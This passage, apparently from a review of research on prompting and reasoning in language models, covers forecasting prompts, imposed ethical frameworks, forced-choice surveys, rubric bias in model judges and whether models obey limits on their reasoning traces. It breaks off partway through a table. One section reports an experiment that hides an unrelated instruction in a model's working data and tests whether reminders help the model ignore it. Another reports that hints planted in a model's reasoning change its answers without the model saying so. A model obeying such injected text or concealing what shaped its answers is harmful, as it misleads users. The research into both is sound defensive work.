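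$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{yes})}{P(\text{fact} \mid \text{no})}$$

Suppose a model starts at even odds and reads a report that is twice as likely if the answer is yes. The odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. A second, independent report of the same strength would take them to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if the second report only repeats the first, the forecast should stay at 67%. If the true chance is 67%, forecasting 80% instead worsens the expected Brier score from 0.222 to 0.240. An instruction to produce a new estimate for every piece of information encourages the model to count the repeated report as new evidence.

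The experiment didn't test for double counting, but the forecasts are consistent with it. They were on average 19.9 percentage points away from 50% under the Bayesian prompt, the furthest of any prompt, compared with 13.4 in the control. Confidence alone didn't make forecasts less accurate, since step-by-step forecasts were also further from 50% than the control forecasts (17.2 points) and were if anything slightly more accurate.

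The five-candidates prompt has a more obvious flaw. A model with five different estimates of a probability should usually average them, because picking one discards the other four.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising instructions, added prompts from other sources and included two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt significantly improved accuracy, and combining base rates with step-by-step reasoning made no difference at all. The only significant effect was harmful (+0.023), and it came from a prompt written by experienced human forecasters. That prompt told the model to think of two or three related statements, give new odds for the event assuming each was true, and then make a final forecast.

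As a calculation, that prompt is incomplete. If A is the event and B a related statement, then

$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)$$

The prompt calls for P(A | B), but not for P(B) or P(A | not B). Experienced forecasters presumably fill in these missing estimates unprompted. A model that follows the prompt literally would not have them to weigh against P(A | B), so its forecast could drift towards P(A | B) itself. Forecasts under this prompt averaged 50%, compared with 41.5% to 44.8% for the models' overall averages, which is compatible with such a drift.

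All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do the arithmetic better. They would still have to identify when two pieces of evidence overlap, which can't be determined by a formula.

### Methods from intelligence, law and medicine

Intelligence analysts use a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses to avoid settling on a favourite explanation too early. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, then makes a table showing whether each piece of evidence is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each explanation. The analyst keeps the explanation with the least evidence against it. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models come up with hypotheses, includes this table in its list of structured analytic skills. The list also includes testing hidden assumptions, and supposing that an alternative outcome has happened and working backwards to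 its causes.

The table is meant to find evidence that favors one explanation over another. Suppose a website goes down, and the cause could be an attack or a faulty update. The fact that it went down on a Tuesday fits both explanations, so it doesn't help choose between them. If it went down seconds after someone installed the update, that points strongly to the update. A model's weak point is filling in the individual cells, because it can write a sentence justifying "consistent" for almost any pairing of evidence and explanation. A table full of such entries looks thorough but doesn't show which explanation is more likely.

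Law students learn to state the issue, state the rule, apply the rule to the facts, and then conclude. This order puts the reasons before the conclusion, but it also makes the conclusion depend on the rule. If a language model following this method recalls the wrong rule, or one that a later case has overturned, it will reach the wrong conclusion even if it applies that rule correctly.

One method doctors use is to summarise the case, list the diseases that could explain it, compare each with the findings, and then choose a diagnosis or the next test. This guards against fixing on the first disease that comes to mind, but it can't lead to the right diagnosis if the doctor leaves that disease off the list.

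Testing whether any of these methods makes a model more accurate would require giving the same model the same cases under at least four conditions: the bare question, a plain request for steps, the professional method, and a prompt that matches the method in length and number of sections but uses neutral headings. Jo's car wash experiments, for example, did not compare STAR with a plain request for steps. The cases would also need answers that don't depend on whether the reasoning sounds professional.

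*GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool that helps people lay out arguments from a collection of documents. The evaluation consists of scenarios from all three professions and feedback from experts. In the intelligence scenario, an analyst writes two competing five-year judgments and checks both against the documents. A developer can learn from this whether professionals would find the tool useful, but not how often a model reaches the right answer with it.

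### Structures that come from models themselves

Perhaps human methods are the wrong ones to impose. Self-Discover, a method from 2024, instead gave the model a list of general reasoning strategies, such as breaking a problem into parts, and had it select the relevant ones, adapt them to the task and arrange them into a plan before solving it.

Li, Kargupta and colleagues used successful reasoning traces to identify, for each type of problem, the elements of reasoning most associated with correct answers and their order. In successful traces on dilemmas, for example, models first separated the competing positions, then generated possible resolutions, and then worked out the consequences of each. The researchers turned these sequences into instructions. Given these instructions, the strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points in accuracy on loosely defined problems and 18.8 points on dilemmas,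 while weaker models lost accuracy.

This is the best result for prescribed structure on open-ended problems. One reason to expect it is that solving a loosely defined problem includes choosing a procedure, whereas on an algorithmic problem the procedure is usually known and the difficulty is carrying it out. Li, Kargupta and colleagues found that the association between elements of reasoning and success was 2.4 times as strong on the loosely defined problems.

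However, the gain is largest on dilemmas, where the measure of accuracy is least reliable. Dilemmas have no correct answer, so GPT-4.1 compared each response with one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. A model that follows the guidance will set out the positions, the options and their consequences, which may simply make its answer more like Claude's. A useful comparison would be equally long guidance that lists the same steps in a different order. If that worked just as well, the benefit would not come from the order of steps taken from successful traces.

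Dong and Fan (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning*, asked DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to begin each sentence of its reasoning with one of 23 tags, such as "decompose", "verify" or "counterexample". They didn't prescribe an order for the tags, but they started the reasoning for the model with a "rephrase" tag and a remark about its own thinking. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy barely changed, from 92.9% to 93.0%, while the average length fell from 2,945 tokens to 1,577. Two sets of science and general-knowledge questions showed similar reductions in length and accuracy gains of 0.8 points. On a set of easier competition problems, which the model answered perfectly with or without the tags, the tags made its reasoning about 20% longer.

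So the tags saved time and left accuracy roughly unchanged. It isn't clear that they saved time by organising the model's reasoning. In one printed example, the model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates and sensibly uses the "case_analysis" tag to introduce the special case in which the usual formula would divide by zero. But it tags the sentence where it notices the problem "reverse", which doesn't describe it, and in another example it uses "conclusion", a tag that isn't on the list. A plain instruction to write one short sentence per step might have saved as many tokens.

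Dong and Fan also fine-tuned two copies of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. One copy trained on tagged solutions to 500 hard problems, and the other, a good control, trained on untagged solutions to the same problems. The tagged version did better on all six test sets, for example by 84.5% to 82.0% on MATH500. Both of those scores have a reported uncertainty of about 1.7 points, so a single gap of that size doesn't mean much, but the consistency is encouraging. Both versions did worse than the original model on a broad multiple-choice exam. The original scored 50.6%, the tagged version 46.7%, and the untagged version 44.8%.

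Part of the advantage probably comes from length again. Responses were limited to about 8,000 tokens, and Dong and Fan report that 17% hit the limit without the structured training, compared with 10% with it. In another of their tables, the original model scores 84.9% on MATH500, compared with 80.3% under that limit, presumably because it had more room to write. The tagged model scores 85.6% in the same table, so its lead shrinks from 4.2 points to 0.7.

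## How far do imposed viewpoints and fixed answer options move a model's judgments?

Unlike a forecast, a judgment about whether a doctor should break a patient's confidence to prevent harm can't be checked against later events. When a scaffold changes a model's answer to such a question, we can measure the change but can't say that the model erred. The same is true of many political questions and of judgments about an essay's quality.

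### Telling a model what to look for

Interpreting a text is a useful place to start, because some interpretive tasks do have agreed answers. One is the task that Kim and colleagues used, labelling pairs of sentences as implication, contradiction or open. Across four versions of the instruction, which differed only in what they stressed, their three small models gave 24%, 35% and 57% of the pairs more than one label. These are the results for Mistral-7B, the model in the middle:

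| What the instruction stressed | Contradictions recognised | Open cases recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 18.7% | 77.2% | 62.4% |
| Support | 5.4% | 89.2% | 61.4% |
| Incompatibility | 45.2% | 77.8% | 71.0% |
| Missing information | 1.2% | 96.4% | 52.0% |

With the neutral instruction, Mistral missed most contradictions. An instruction to look for incompatibility partly corrected this and barely hurt performance on the other labels. An instruction to look for missing information made Mistral miss even more contradictions. So whether a viewpoint helped depended on which way the model was already biased.

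Stressing refutation didn't always improve accuracy. On a second task, checking claims against evidence, it raised the share of false claims that Mistral caught from 10.8% to 29.9%. But the share of true claims Mistral accepted fell from 70.7% to 37.7%, and its accuracy also fell.

Kim and colleagues used only one wording for each viewpoint, so some of the relabelling may come from sensitivity to phrasing. But most of the shifts were towards the relation named in the instruction, which phrasing alone wouldn't explain. For a moral question, the first two columns of such a table could count "wrong" and "permissible" verdicts, but nobody could fill in the last column.

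### Fixing one ethical framework

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model judges better when it keeps to a single ethical framework. They gave six OpenAI models 100 moral scenarios under four conditions. The models reasoned in structured steps or in free form, and either chose their own frameworks or had to use one specified in the prompt.

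Huang and colleagues ran each scenario through five fixed frameworks and reported the mean. Deontology judges an act by duties and rules, act utilitarianism by its total consequences, and virtue ethics by the character it shows. Contractualism uses principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and contractarianism uses rules that self-interested people would agree to.

| | Framework free | Framework fixed |
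|---|---|---|
| Structured steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free form | 53.8% | 54.0% |

Structure raised accuracy by 7.0 points when the models chose their own frameworks and lowered it by 0.6 points when they were assigned one. Huang and colleagues conclude that fixing a framework eliminates the benefit of structure, and that models judge best when they combine several viewpoints in an organised way. The models followed the instruction to use the assigned framework, which was dominant in about 96% of the constrained responses.

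The averaging makes this conclusion too strong. If structure raised accuracy by 7 points under three of the frameworks and lowered it by 12 under the other two, the mean effect would still be −0.6. The experiment therefore shows the average effect of assigning a framework regardless of the question. A person who wanted a single-framework analysis would probably choose one that suited the case, and a model free to choose may do the same. In Huang and colleagues' larger main experiment, reasoning about duty scenarios most often ended in deontology and reasoning about character-trait scenarios in virtue ethics, although the prompt named neither. Separate accuracy figures for each framework would help.

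Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the free-form condition with fixed frameworks used the same averaging and lost nothing. The prompts may have interfered with each other. If the structured prompt kept its usual four steps, the third step was to evaluate the scenario from multiple perspectives, but another instruction allowed only one, so the model could do little in that step.

The scoring method is another possible explanation. In the researchers' pilot study, keyword matching couldn't score hedged verdicts such as "morally questionable". If the experiment used similar scoring and models hedged most when they wrote freely with no set framework, the 53.8% would be too low and structure would look more helpful than it was.

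"Accuracy" here means agreement with the labels that came with the datasets. One dataset includes the case of someone who declines to be a bridesmaid at a friend's wedding, and labels this as neutral on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. A utilitarian who counts the friend's disappointment might call it bad, and a contractarian might call it good because self-interested people would want the freedom to refuse. The scoring would mark both as wrong, even if both had applied their theories correctly. Some of the 7-point loss could therefore come from differences between moral theories and common opinion.

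The sample is also small. The six models come from one company and answered the same 100 scenarios, and the pattern held in five of them. By contrast, *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) tested 12 open-source models on four datasets and reports that prompts based on values and ethical theories improved performance, especially for small and medium-sized models. So naming a theory doesn't generally reduce agreement with the labels.

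### A step that turns utilitarian

Prescribed steps can favour a viewpoint even when they don't name one. In the main experiment, GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B worked through four steps on 1,200 scenarios: identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate from multiple perspectives, and integrate the analysis. Another model then divided 100 points among the five frameworks for each step. At the third step, utilitarianism received the most points in all three models, about 28, compared with 20 under an even split.

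Huang and colleagues call this a shared pattern of deliberation but concede that the phrase "multiple perspectives" may have caused it. That seems likely, because considering each affected person's perspective in turn is close to adding up benefits and harms.

Another reason for doubt is that the sequence of steps the researchers describe as empirically derived came partly from an example in their own earlier prompt. That prompt let the models choose how many steps to write but included an example whose third step was "Evaluate consequences and harms". Of GPT-4o's 280 four-step responses, 261 reused the example's labels for the first three steps. The researchers then looked for common patterns in responses like these, found consequences as the third step, and reworded that step in neutral language.

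The utilitarian peak remained when neutral wording removed the explicit instruction, and also when the researchers scored the steps with a different set of five frameworks. To test whether the peak comes from the models themselves, one could swap the second and third steps, or replace "multiple perspectives" with "the strongest objection anyone could raise". If the peak moved with these changes, the prompt would be producing it.

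Similar caution applies to the related finding that models "switch" frameworks in 55% to 58% of transitions. The leading framework at a step received 36 points on average, so a small change in emphasis could move another framework into the lead.

### Does thinking change the verdict or only the label?

A thinking mode gives a model time to reason without telling it which viewpoint to take. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) ran five models on 100 moral scenarios with this mode on and off. The models gave a verdict on each scenario and then picked the ethical framework behind it from six options, including "other". Each model answered three times per condition, and Madur compared the majority answers.

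| Model | Verdict changed | Framework label changed | Mean thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

In every model, thinking changed the stated rationale more often than the verdict. Some difference would appear even if thinking had no effect, because the models chose the rationale from six options and the verdict from two. Even when the models repeated a question in the same mode, the rationale varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios and the verdict on 0 to 7. Comparing two separate batches of answers without thinking would show how much of the change in rationale is noise.

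The prompt also listed the verdict before the framework and the reasons. A model that followed this order without thinking first had already written its verdict when it chose a framework label, so it is unsurprising that the label is easier to change than the verdict.

"Thinking" also meant very different things across the five models. Claude's thinking averaged 33 tokens, about two sentences, so its stable verdicts are weak evidence about the effects of long deliberation. Gemini's "off" setting still allowed minimal thinking.

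The five models disagreed on 21 scenarios when they answered without thinking. With thinking, the average number of agreeing pairs on those scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Madur treats this rise as suggestive, because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Chance alone also predicts some of the rise, since scenarios selected because the models disagreed the first time will tend to show more agreement the second time. For the same reason, scenarios that start with full agreement will tend to lose some, and on four of the other 79, one model disagreed with the rest after thinking.

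### How forced choice manufactures opinions

Fixed answer options can have a larger effect than an imposed viewpoint, because they can remove the answer a model would otherwise give. Suppose a model, when asked about a tax, declines to take sides 90% of the time, agrees 6% of the time and disagrees 4% of the time. If the format allows only agreeing or disagreeing, and those two answers keep their proportions, the model agrees 60% of the time. At a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely option, it agrees every time. The model then appears to hold a firm opinion, although it originally agreed only two percentage points more often than it disagreed.

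Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that published research had this problem. The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four.

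When Röttger and colleagues left out that pressure, Zephyr and three of the four GPT models they tested never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant of the ten models gave one only 76% of the time. In 100 invalid responses that the researchers read, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion in 95%, argued for both sides in 63%, and refused to answer in only 6%. Adding threats such as "or I will lose my job" made some models comply and others stop complying.

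Small changes in wording altered the results for the two models that complied most. Across ten paraphrases of the question, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B on 14. Each model's position on the compass moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

Röttger and colleagues also asked for free text, such as a blog post, while still requiring a clear stance. On about a third of the propositions, each model went from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in prose. No proposition shifted the other way. The researchers describe the overall shift as right-leaning and libertarian. But if the models had mostly been agreeing with left-wing and authoritarian propositions, a general tendency to disagree in prose could produce the same shift without any change in politics.

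Newer models may be less sensitive to paraphrase. Each of the five models Madur tested gave both wordings of a scenario the same verdict in at least nine of ten pairs, though ten pairs is a small sample. Wording can still matter when it triggers a refusal. An earlier study had found that GPT-4o gave fewer utilitarian answers than a reasoning model did to the trolley problem, in which one can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, found that this apparent commitment to duty came from safety refusals, which the advisory question "Should I...?" had triggered. When he asked whether the act is morally permissible, all four OpenAI models he tested converged on the utilitarian answer.

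### What a neutral option adds

The obvious remedy is to let the model abstain. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their preferences and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends." Depending on the model, they chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time, which a forced choice would have hidden.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that in tests of social bias, adding a neutral option rarely shifted models' preferences by more than 5 percentage points. *Mind the Gap* counted how often models committed to an answer, whereas this study measured which way they leaned when they did, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. In the tax example, a model that declines 90% of the time still leans 60 to 40 when it does answer. A forced choice can preserve the direction of a preference and still badly exaggerate how often the model expresses one.

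Models can also abstain because of the answer options they are given, not just because they are uncertain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" as an option to true-or-false questions that three models had mostly answered correctly. The models then abstained 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. Adding the option to multiple-choice questions had little effect. Whether a model appears neutral or opinionated can therefore depend on whether it is offered a neutral option.

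*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that even moving the neutral option changed whether the model answered or abstained on 7.8% of the items in a social-bias test. Most of these changes cancelled out, so a single fixed order misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 points.

Moral dilemmas usually come with two options. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added two more, a compromise and a way of reframing the problem, and collected human choices with two and with four options. This changes the question more than adding "Depends" does, because someone who picks the compromise has made a decision that the original question didn't allow.

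Researchers have practical reasons to keep forced choice. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) collected millions of responses across different personas, which would have been impractical with open-ended text. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) allowed only "agree" and "disagree", partly because models use the middle of a scale inconsistently. Both studies compare a model with itself under different conditions. A crude measure may be good enough for that comparison, but only if it distorts the answers equally in each condition. A persona that makes a model more willing to take sides would violate that assumption.

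Studies disagree about which way forced choice shifts the results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews studies that found nearly random answers after correcting for the order and labels of the options, stronger cultural patterns after removing the options, and fairly consistent answers both with and without options.

### Rubrics and the scores of model judges

A model judge also works under an imposed viewpoint, because its rubric defines what deserves a high score. We expect scores to change when the criteria change, but they also change after edits to the rubric that don't affect its meaning.

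*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers on rubrics but kept the descriptions, so a 5 that had meant excellent now meant poor. A judge that relied on the descriptions would give the same assessments after the numbers were converted back. To account for randomness, the study also reran each judge without reversing the scale. Reversing the scale caused at least as much disagreement as rerunning the judge in all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, though the size of the effect varied. The judges probably associate high numbers with quality regardless of the rubric's descriptions.

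*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores also changed with the order of the rubric's levels, the symbols for the levels and the reference answer. It recommends listing the levels from best to worst, using letters or Roman numerals, and including a reference answer that earns full marks. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge texts using reordered and reworded rubrics. Scores shifted more with methods that relied directly on the rubric's text than with a method that first turned it into a fixed specification and adjusted the scores afterwards. The methods differed less when the rubrics were short and simple.

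In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a classifier given only the rubric's wording predicted the judge's verdict better than chance. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because a perfect judge would also be somewhat predictable. For example, most responses will fail a criterion that requires a rare detail.

Huang and colleagues provide a clear case of a rubric producing a result. They had a model rate the coherence of moral reasoning, showed it the dominant framework at each step, and told it to score reasoning that kept to one framework 80 to 100 and reasoning that switched frameworks 20 to 50. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with the researchers' own formula for consistency, though they say this is not independent validation. Human annotators, who did not see the framework labels, gave consistent and switching reasoning nearly the same average score, about 81 out of 100. A developer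 who saw only the model's ratings might well conclude that switching makes moral reasoning incoherent.

### What a framework implies and what a model holds

When a prompt imposes a framework, the model's answer is conditional on that framework. If someone asks for a utilitarian analysis of whether to close Mill Street to cars and the model answers "yes", this is evidence about what utilitarianism implies, provided the model applied the theory properly, but not evidence that the model would recommend closing the street if nobody had named a theory.

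A model may reason from a viewpoint when told to, yet never adopt it on its own. Huang and colleagues found no contractarian responses among the 621 in which a model kept to one framework of its own accord. When they told the same three models to reason only as contractarians, that framework was dominant in 94.2% of responses. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) puts 27 trolley problems to models under ten ethical perspectives. This design can show how verdicts depend on the perspective, but a verdict given under one of them doesn't reveal the model's default.

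Even the conditional question requires checking that the model used the theory. A response can mention "the greatest good" and then decide on other grounds, or reach the typical utilitarian verdict through different reasoning. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) scores whether a response uses the framework's standard, applies it to the situation, and supports the conclusion with it. It gives no credit for naming the framework or agreeing with its usual verdict.

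*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the names of theories out of its prompts to study a model's own tendencies. It argues that naming the theories would test whether the model follows instructions, and would encourage it to match keywords such as "utilitarian" with phrases such as "maximize welfare". This is sensible, but the prompts still convey a viewpoint without the names. The utilitarian prompts ask which of two scenarios is preferable, and the deontological ones ask whether a scenario should occur. Kim and colleagues changed many labels with differences between prompts no larger than this.

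Since no wording is neutral, the best evidence that a model "holds" a view is that the model expresses it across many wordings and formats. Röttger and colleagues found some propositions on which their models took the same position regardless of how they were asked. The researchers still recommend making claims about particular uses rather than about a model's values in general. For example, a few hundred varied prompts could test the claim that a model usually argues for lower taxes when it writes opinion pieces.

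## Do models obey limits set on their reasoning, and what do the limits cost?

Someone who asks a reasoning model for a utilitarian analysis, or for no more than 80 words of thinking, usually wants to change how it reasons. But the model writes a reasoning trace before its response, and it may apply the instruction only to the response. The instruction then changes how the answer looks without guiding the reasoning behind it.

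### Instructions that don't reach the trace

In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how often models follow instructions about their reasoning. They paired each of 300 questions on mathematics, science and common sense with one of six instructions that software can check: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a fixed disclaimer, use JSON, write only in capitals, or avoid commas. Six open-weight models received each instruction in two versions, one about the reasoning trace and one about reasoning written out in the response.

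On average, the models complied 57.3% of the time in the response but only 15.6% of the time in the trace. Qwen3-235B, which had the highest compliance in the response at 78.7%, complied only 25.0% of the time in the trace. The results hardly changed when Kwon and colleagues gave three models a prompt that named the tags around the trace, so confusion about which text "reasoning" referred to probably doesn't explain the gap.

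No model ever wrote its trace in JSON or in capitals. The best result was from DeepSeek-R1, which always reasoned in the requested language. All six models scored over 27% on that instruction, but a model that ignored it and always reasoned in English would score 27%, because 14 of the 52 language instructions asked for English. The word limit came from the shortest fifth of the traces that GPT-OSS-120B wrote without a limit, so that model should also meet it about 20% of the time by chance. The true rate of obedience in the trace is therefore probably below 15.6%.

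Models complied less often in the trace on harder sets of problems. Across the five sources of questions, compliance in the trace had an average correlation of 0.78 with the model's accuracy, but each correlation is based on five data points, and only two of the six would be statistically significant. Difficulty seems to affect compliance in the response as well. Qwen3-235B's compliance was 69.8 points higher in the response than in the trace on GSM8K, but only 26.2 points higher on AIME problems. Given the correlation, its compliance in the trace was probably no higher on AIME, so its compliance in the response probably fell by more than 40 points.

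In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) told open reasoning models to begin their thinking with "I am a large language model" while answering 198 science questions. Only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small did so more than half the time, and then just barely. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote the sentence in about 90% of cases, but usually at the end of its reasoning. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B tended to put it at the start of the response instead, so they picked up the instruction but applied it to the wrong text. The models failed in the same ways when told to use a more relevant sentence, about checking that they had understood the question.

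Closed models also follow instructions about their reasoning less often than they follow instructions about their answers, according to *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*.

### A hypothesis about training

Kwon and colleagues suggest that training may be the cause, though they did not test this. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for a correct final answer and pay little attention to the form of the trace. If a user asks for a trace in capitals, and the model writes one in lower case that reaches the right answer and one in capitals that doesn't, this training reinforces the lower-case trace. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) also notes that training encourages or discourages a trace as a whole, often based on its outcome.

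If this is right, models should be careful about any formatting that affects their reward. Chen, Mao and colleagues report that when Phi-4-reasoning-plus answered questions about code, it kept checking in its trace whether the final answer had the required tags. They point out that reward software can only credit an answer it can find. This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence comes from one model. A better test would train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one would also be rewarded for following instructions in its trace.

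Training on compliant traces improves compliance. Kwon and colleagues rewrote traces from GPT-OSS-20B to follow the instructions, then trained the model on 238 of them. Its compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With another 715 examples, compliance reached 44%, but accuracy fell to 68%. Kwon and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to overfitting. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* tries to avoid this by editing only the first place where a trace breaks the instruction, and training the model on that edit instead of the whole trace. It reports that compliance improved and the model kept most of its other skills.

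Telling a model that it had disobeyed and letting it try again raised compliance by 16.6 points on average, but no model reached 45%. Much of that gain came from the word limit, which the models met more easily because their second traces were often shorter anyway.

### Writing the instruction into the trace

A developer who controls the generation loop can insert an instruction directly into the trace instead of relying on the model to carry it over from the prompt. In *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), software detects a trigger in the trace, such as the marker that opens it, and inserts a sentence there. If the user wants an itinerary without commas, the trace begins "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas". Inserting the sentence at the start worked better than at the end or after words such as "wait".

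The largest gain on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions about the response, was 6.7 percentage points over the plain prompt, for R1-Qwen-32B. But the sentence inserted in the reasoning trace repeats an instruction that the plain prompt gives only once. When the prompt also repeated the instruction, the advantage of putting it in the trace shrank to 1.9 points, or about ten of the 500 prompts.

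A second experiment hid an unrelated instruction in the data the model was working on and measured how often the model ignored it, as it should:

| Model | Plain prompt | Reminder in prompt | Reminder in trace | Both reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 43.4% |

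Moving the reminder from the prompt to the trace helped two models, made no difference to one and hurt QwQ-32B. The average gain was 0.6 points. Putting the reminder in both places worked best for every model, but it also meant that the model read the reminder twice. Repeating the reminder within the prompt would show whether the location matters.

Text inserted into a model's reasoning can change its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three open models on questions where their answers included a particular element over 99% of the time. Hints planted in the thinking section lowered that share by 73 to 92 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1 resisted more than the two Qwen models and, oddly, resisted plausible hints more than extreme ones.

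Longer insertions can also improve accuracy. Chen, Mao and colleagues' small Qwen3 models didn't follow instructions about their reasoning, so the researchers had them summarise their traces, edit the summaries and expand them again. The edits added or removed particular habits, such as checking that a method applies to the problem. Answering from the edited traces improved accuracy on graduate-level science questions for three of the four models. The fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, lost too much in the summarising for the edits to make up.

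In *Retrieval-of-Thought*, Ahmed, Khan and colleagues (2025) compared putting a whole plan, instead of a sentence, in the prompt with putting it inside the trace. They broke about 3,340 solution templates into steps and linked similar steps across problems. For each new problem, their software follows these links to assemble a plan of up to eight steps.

They built a similar store for science questions. Averaged over five Qwen3 models, accuracy on those questions was 45.6% without a plan, 46.6% with the plan in the prompt and 38.9% with the same plan in the trace. The samples seem to be small, since the reported percentages fit as few as 43 to 68 questions per model, but accuracy was lower with the plan in the trace than in the prompt for four of the five models.

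Putting the plan in the trace also shortened the output by 44.5% to 80.3%. Perhaps the model treats a plan in the prompt as advice, but treats a plan in the trace as reasoning it has already done, and so answers too soon. Accuracy fell less in mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B scored about 44% with 8,000 tokens when the plan was in its trace, compared with 46% with 11,000 tokens and no plan.

### Making the reasoning shorter

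There are more direct ways to shorten reasoning. A short-draft prompt asks for a few words per step, such as "14 × 23 = 322; less 37 = 285", instead of full sentences. This keeps the intermediate results, but it works only if the model obeys, and the results on word limits give little reason to expect that inside a trace. Forced stopping, or budget forcing, cuts the trace off at a set number of tokens. Software can also skip thinking altogether by supplying a thinking section that is already closed, so that the model goes straight to its response, or stop the trace when a probe indicates that the model has settled on an answer.

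How much a limit hurts performance depends on whether the missing text contained results the model needed. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, could solve almost no competition problems without a chain of thought. But a model that skips its reasoning trace may still be able to write steps in its response, so an empty trace doesn't always mean the model answered without reasoning.

Some of the text in a reasoning trace seems dispensable. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) lowered the scores of words such as "wait", "hmm", "however" and "maybe" before the software picked each token. A penalty of λ divides the odds of picking a word by $e^{\lambda}$, so a penalty of 3 reduces a 50% chance to about 5%. On MATH500 problems, this shortened the responses of a small, 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model by about 1,000 tokens each and barely changed its accuracy at any level of difficulty. Inserting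 a single "wait" made further uses of the word up to 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions, so some apparent hesitation may come from the model continuing its own pattern. A larger model might benefit more from reconsidering its work.

A shorter trace that is slightly less accurate can still be the better use of tokens. Suppose a long trace answers a yes-or-no question correctly 64% of the time, and a short one with a third of the tokens does so 60% of the time. For the price of one long trace, a developer could run three short ones and take the majority answer. If their errors were independent, this would be right with probability

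$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

In practice, a model often repeats the same mistake, which could give the long trace the advantage again. Comparisons between methods therefore need equal token budgets, but most of the savings described here come from comparing outputs of different lengths.

Ahmed and colleagues do report a few results for outputs of nearly equal length. In one experiment on competition mathematics, adding a plan to the prompt changed average output length by about 1% or less in three models. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 31.8% in Qwen3-0.6B and from 77.3% to 89.4% in Qwen3-8B, but fell from 86.4% to 83.3% in Qwen3-4B. The setup favoured gains, because the researchers had built the store of steps from near-copies of the test problems.

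### What survived of the claim about banned words

Researchers can also ask a model to avoid words instead of penalising them in the software. An earlier study by Jehu-Appiah reported that banning the verb "to be" or "to have" improved some kinds of reasoning, supposedly because it forced the model to be more explicit. For example, the model would have to replace "The cause is X" with an account of what X does. But the study compared the bans only with an unconstrained prompt, so any extra instruction might have had the same effect.

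Jehu-Appiah (2026), in *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*, added two active controls, which are alternative treatments that lack the supposed cause. One banned 20 filler words such as "very" and "just", which should not affect logic. The other banned nothing and told the model to check its assumptions, consider alternatives and so on. Six models answered 130 questions four times under each condition. These are the accuracies for first attempts that obeyed the ban:

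| Model | No ban | No "to be" | No "to have" | Advice on checking | No filler words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 91.6% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
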